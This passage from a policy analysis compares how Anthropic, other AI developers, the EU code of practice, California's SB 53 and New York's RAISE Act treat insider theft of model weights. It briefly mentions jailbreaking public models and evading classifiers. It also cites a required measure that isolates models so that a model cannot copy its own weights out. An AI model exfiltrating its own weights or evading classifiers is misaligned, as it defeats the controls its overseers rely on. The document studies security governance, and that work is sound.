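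The August report disclosed an internal model Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't intend to release it. According to Zvi, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers only to invited users. Zvi thinks a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticizes Anthropic for still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

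One of Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders is also weaker for a model used only internally. In May 2025, the company argued that people were more likely to get a model without safeguards through a public jailbreak than through theft. The public can't query an internal-only model, so it can't jailbreak one. In the earlier invented example, unguarded use from jailbreaks would fall to zero, leaving theft as the main concern.

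The argument is still somewhat persuasive if a public model is almost as capable, because a weapons maker who can jailbreak the public model gains only a little more by stealing the internal one. According to the same commentary, the public model Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5 but has broader classifiers to block dangerous requests. The comparison with a public model is reassuring about Model 2 only if those classifiers are easy to evade, which would itself be a problem. If they work well, stealing the weights is much more valuable, because a thief who copies Fable 5's weights also has the restricted model.

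### Security goals for 2027

In its roadmap, Anthropic sets goals for improving security but calls them public goals, not firm commitments. The broadest is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 1, 2027. Anthropic expects these to make it much harder to compromise its weights or its training. The improvements could include limits on engineers' access, but Anthropic doesn't mention insiders in the goal.

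Anthropic forecasts that its models might automate research in early 2027, which would make the target date several months too late. The roadmap's list of what Anthropic expects to have mostly finished by early 2027 includes the "eyes on everything" monitoring goal but not the broad set of security improvements.

Anthropic has already had to choose between long-term and immediate security work. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier roadmap entries, lists a study of confidential computing across the whole life of a model among February's candidates for ambitious research. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a machine processes it, even from the machine's administrators, so it could limit a group of insiders that access lists often miss. In April, Anthropic selected two other projects, on isolated research environments and on verifying which weights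 produced an output.

A month later, it moved the first deadline for the isolated environments from May 15 to September 30 so that it could assign more people to general security improvements. This was probably sensible, since ordinary weaknesses are easier for an insider to exploit. By October, it had listed the controls an isolated environment would need and begun implementing them.

### How other developers' frameworks compare

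Other developers also publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but these differ widely in how they treat insiders. The dates in the table are important because companies revise their frameworks often and may have replaced some of the versions listed.

| Developer and document | Insiders in the text | Main controls | RAND level | Commitment or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework | Insider threats have their own entry in the governance framework | Need-to-know access, screening, training, monitoring, restricted execution | None in the Preparedness Framework | Commits to security controls for models it rates High; promises no particular level of protection against insiders |
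| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Covered indirectly, through RAND's levels | Those of the RAND level | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Recommended levels for the industry |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | People with access, but not as a class of attacker | Access for a core research team or a few experts | None | Commits to limit access; at the highest risk level, security depends on what is feasible and practicable |
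| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No separate category; the stated attacker is a motivated non-state actor | Security standards in general terms | None | Claims protection against that attacker |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | "Insider threats" | Restricted access, encryption, layered defenses, attack simulations | Similar to SL3 in its wording | Commits to protect high-risk models against most criminal groups and insider threats |
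| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Covered by the general term "unauthorized access" | Amazon's existing cloud security | None | Commits to security measures once a model crosses a critical threshold |

Microsoft makes the most direct promise. It covers insiders for models that reach its high-risk level, with no explicit exception for engineers who have weight access. Its examples of suitable controls include letting only core research, safety and security teams access the most capable models' weights. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expected to need stronger measures, including hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but acknowledged that the industry had more work to do before such measures would be effective.

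However, Microsoft's promise may seem strong partly because it lacks detail. "Most" could apply only to criminal groups or also to insiders, and the framework doesn't distinguish between an office manager and an engineer who loads weights every day. Anthropic has admitted that it can't claim to stop such engineers. The frameworks alone don't show whether Microsoft has better controls or has examined the hardest cases less closely in public.

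Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale most fully. It recommends security around SL2 for models that pass its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so Google DeepMind's recommendation for weapons-capable models effectively covers fewer insiders than Anthropic's standard, which includes employees without weight access. For models that substantially accelerate research, Google DeepMind's recommendation covers more insiders than Anthropic's existing protections, because SL3 explicitly includes insiders and Anthropic still excludes those with weight access.

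These levels are recommendations for the field, and Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Like Anthropic, it describes the protection it thinks the world needs but does not promise to provide it alone.

OpenAI has described stronger controls than its framework requires. In 2024 it described a rule requiring a second approval, which the framework's insider entry omits. The rule may well still be in force, but OpenAI could drop it without contradicting the entry.

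Meta's framework relies on limiting who has access to a model. If Meta rates a model as high risk, it limits access to a core research team. If it rates the model as critical, it would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. These limits would reduce insider risk even though the framework doesn't treat employees as attackers. But Meta doesn't say how many people are in a core research team, and each of them might be able to copy the weights alone.

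xAI's wording has the opposite difficulty. A dishonest engineer acting for money is a motivated non-state actor in the ordinary sense, so the claim appears to cover even the engineers that Anthropic excludes. That would be a very strong claim for a company that sued one of its own early engineers over an alleged theft of code in the same month that it published the framework. xAI probably had outside attackers in mind. Its claim shows why a developer should state whether its employees are in scope even when its definition of an attacker seems to include them.

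### The EU's code of practice

GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for later laws. This helps explain why those laws often require a company to write and follow its own framework rather than meet a fixed security standard.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is a duty to achieve a result, but the Act doesn't define "adequate" or specify which insiders a provider has to stop.

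The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

A signatory has to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insider threats as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. The signatory then has to adopt measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists several that bear on insiders:

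- Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control that access.
- Limits on who can use the interfaces to the weights, with regular audits of their permissions.
- Records of where unreleased weights are stored, and monitoring of access to them.
- Isolation of AI models, so that a model can't copy its own weights out.

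A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and may introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would give a thief little.

This makes it difficult for a signatory to leave all insiders out of scope, but it is less clear whether it can leave out those with access to the weights. Anthropic could argue that its goal includes insider threats because the goal covers employees without access. But the code's background checks apply specifically to people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights, so Anthropic has duties concerning many of the people it excludes from its public claim. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents, so the exclusion in its Risk Reports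 doesn't by itself show that it is breaking the code.

The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must send the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The public might still never hear of a theft that a company reports to the regulator.

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the Act's rules on these models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, still has to show that its security is adequate, because the Commission enforces the Act and not the code.

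### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

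The phrase "internal parties" has no exception for engineers with access, so a developer can't leave its staff out of the description altogether. But the law doesn't require any particular control, such as a second person's approval, or any particular level of protection. A company could probably satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing a modest insider program and carrying it out.

SB 53 can nevertheless make a voluntary promise binding. If a company's framework requires two people to approve every request for the weights, California can penalize the company for ignoring that rule. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under these rules, a company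 could still replace its access controls with weaker ones if it did so openly.

The laws also give companies a reason to publish less detail, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one and so creates more legal risk. This effect may be limited for Anthropic's RSP because the company addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of the law.

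The law requires a developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold the weights to a foreign company that used them quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it under this provision.

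Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The publicity from a case might matter more to a large developer than the fine.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections address part of the conflict between monitoring and whistleblowing, though a company could still use its logs to identify who made a report.

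### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that posed such a risk. Its definition of a safety incident included the theft of weights, even if nobody had been hurt, provided the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

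Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Because the amendments largely adopted California's definitions, the shorter deadline probably won't apply to most thefts that have not yet injured anyone.

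| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | The code requires a security goal that includes insider threats | The framework must address "internal parties" | Framework duties closely follow California's |
| Required outcome | Adequate cybersecurity | None specific to insiders | None specific to insiders after the amendments |
| Named controls | Listed in the code, with equivalents allowed | None | None |
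| Disclosure | Mainly to the AI Office | Published framework | Published framework |
| Enforcement | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

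New York's new office may matter more than the larger penalties. An attorney general usually acts after learning of a violation, and outsiders rarely learn how a developer controls access to its weights. An office that specializes in these companies could compare their frameworks and notice when one describes its insider controls much less clearly than the others. That would help only if the office has enough technical staff and developers give it more detail than they publish.
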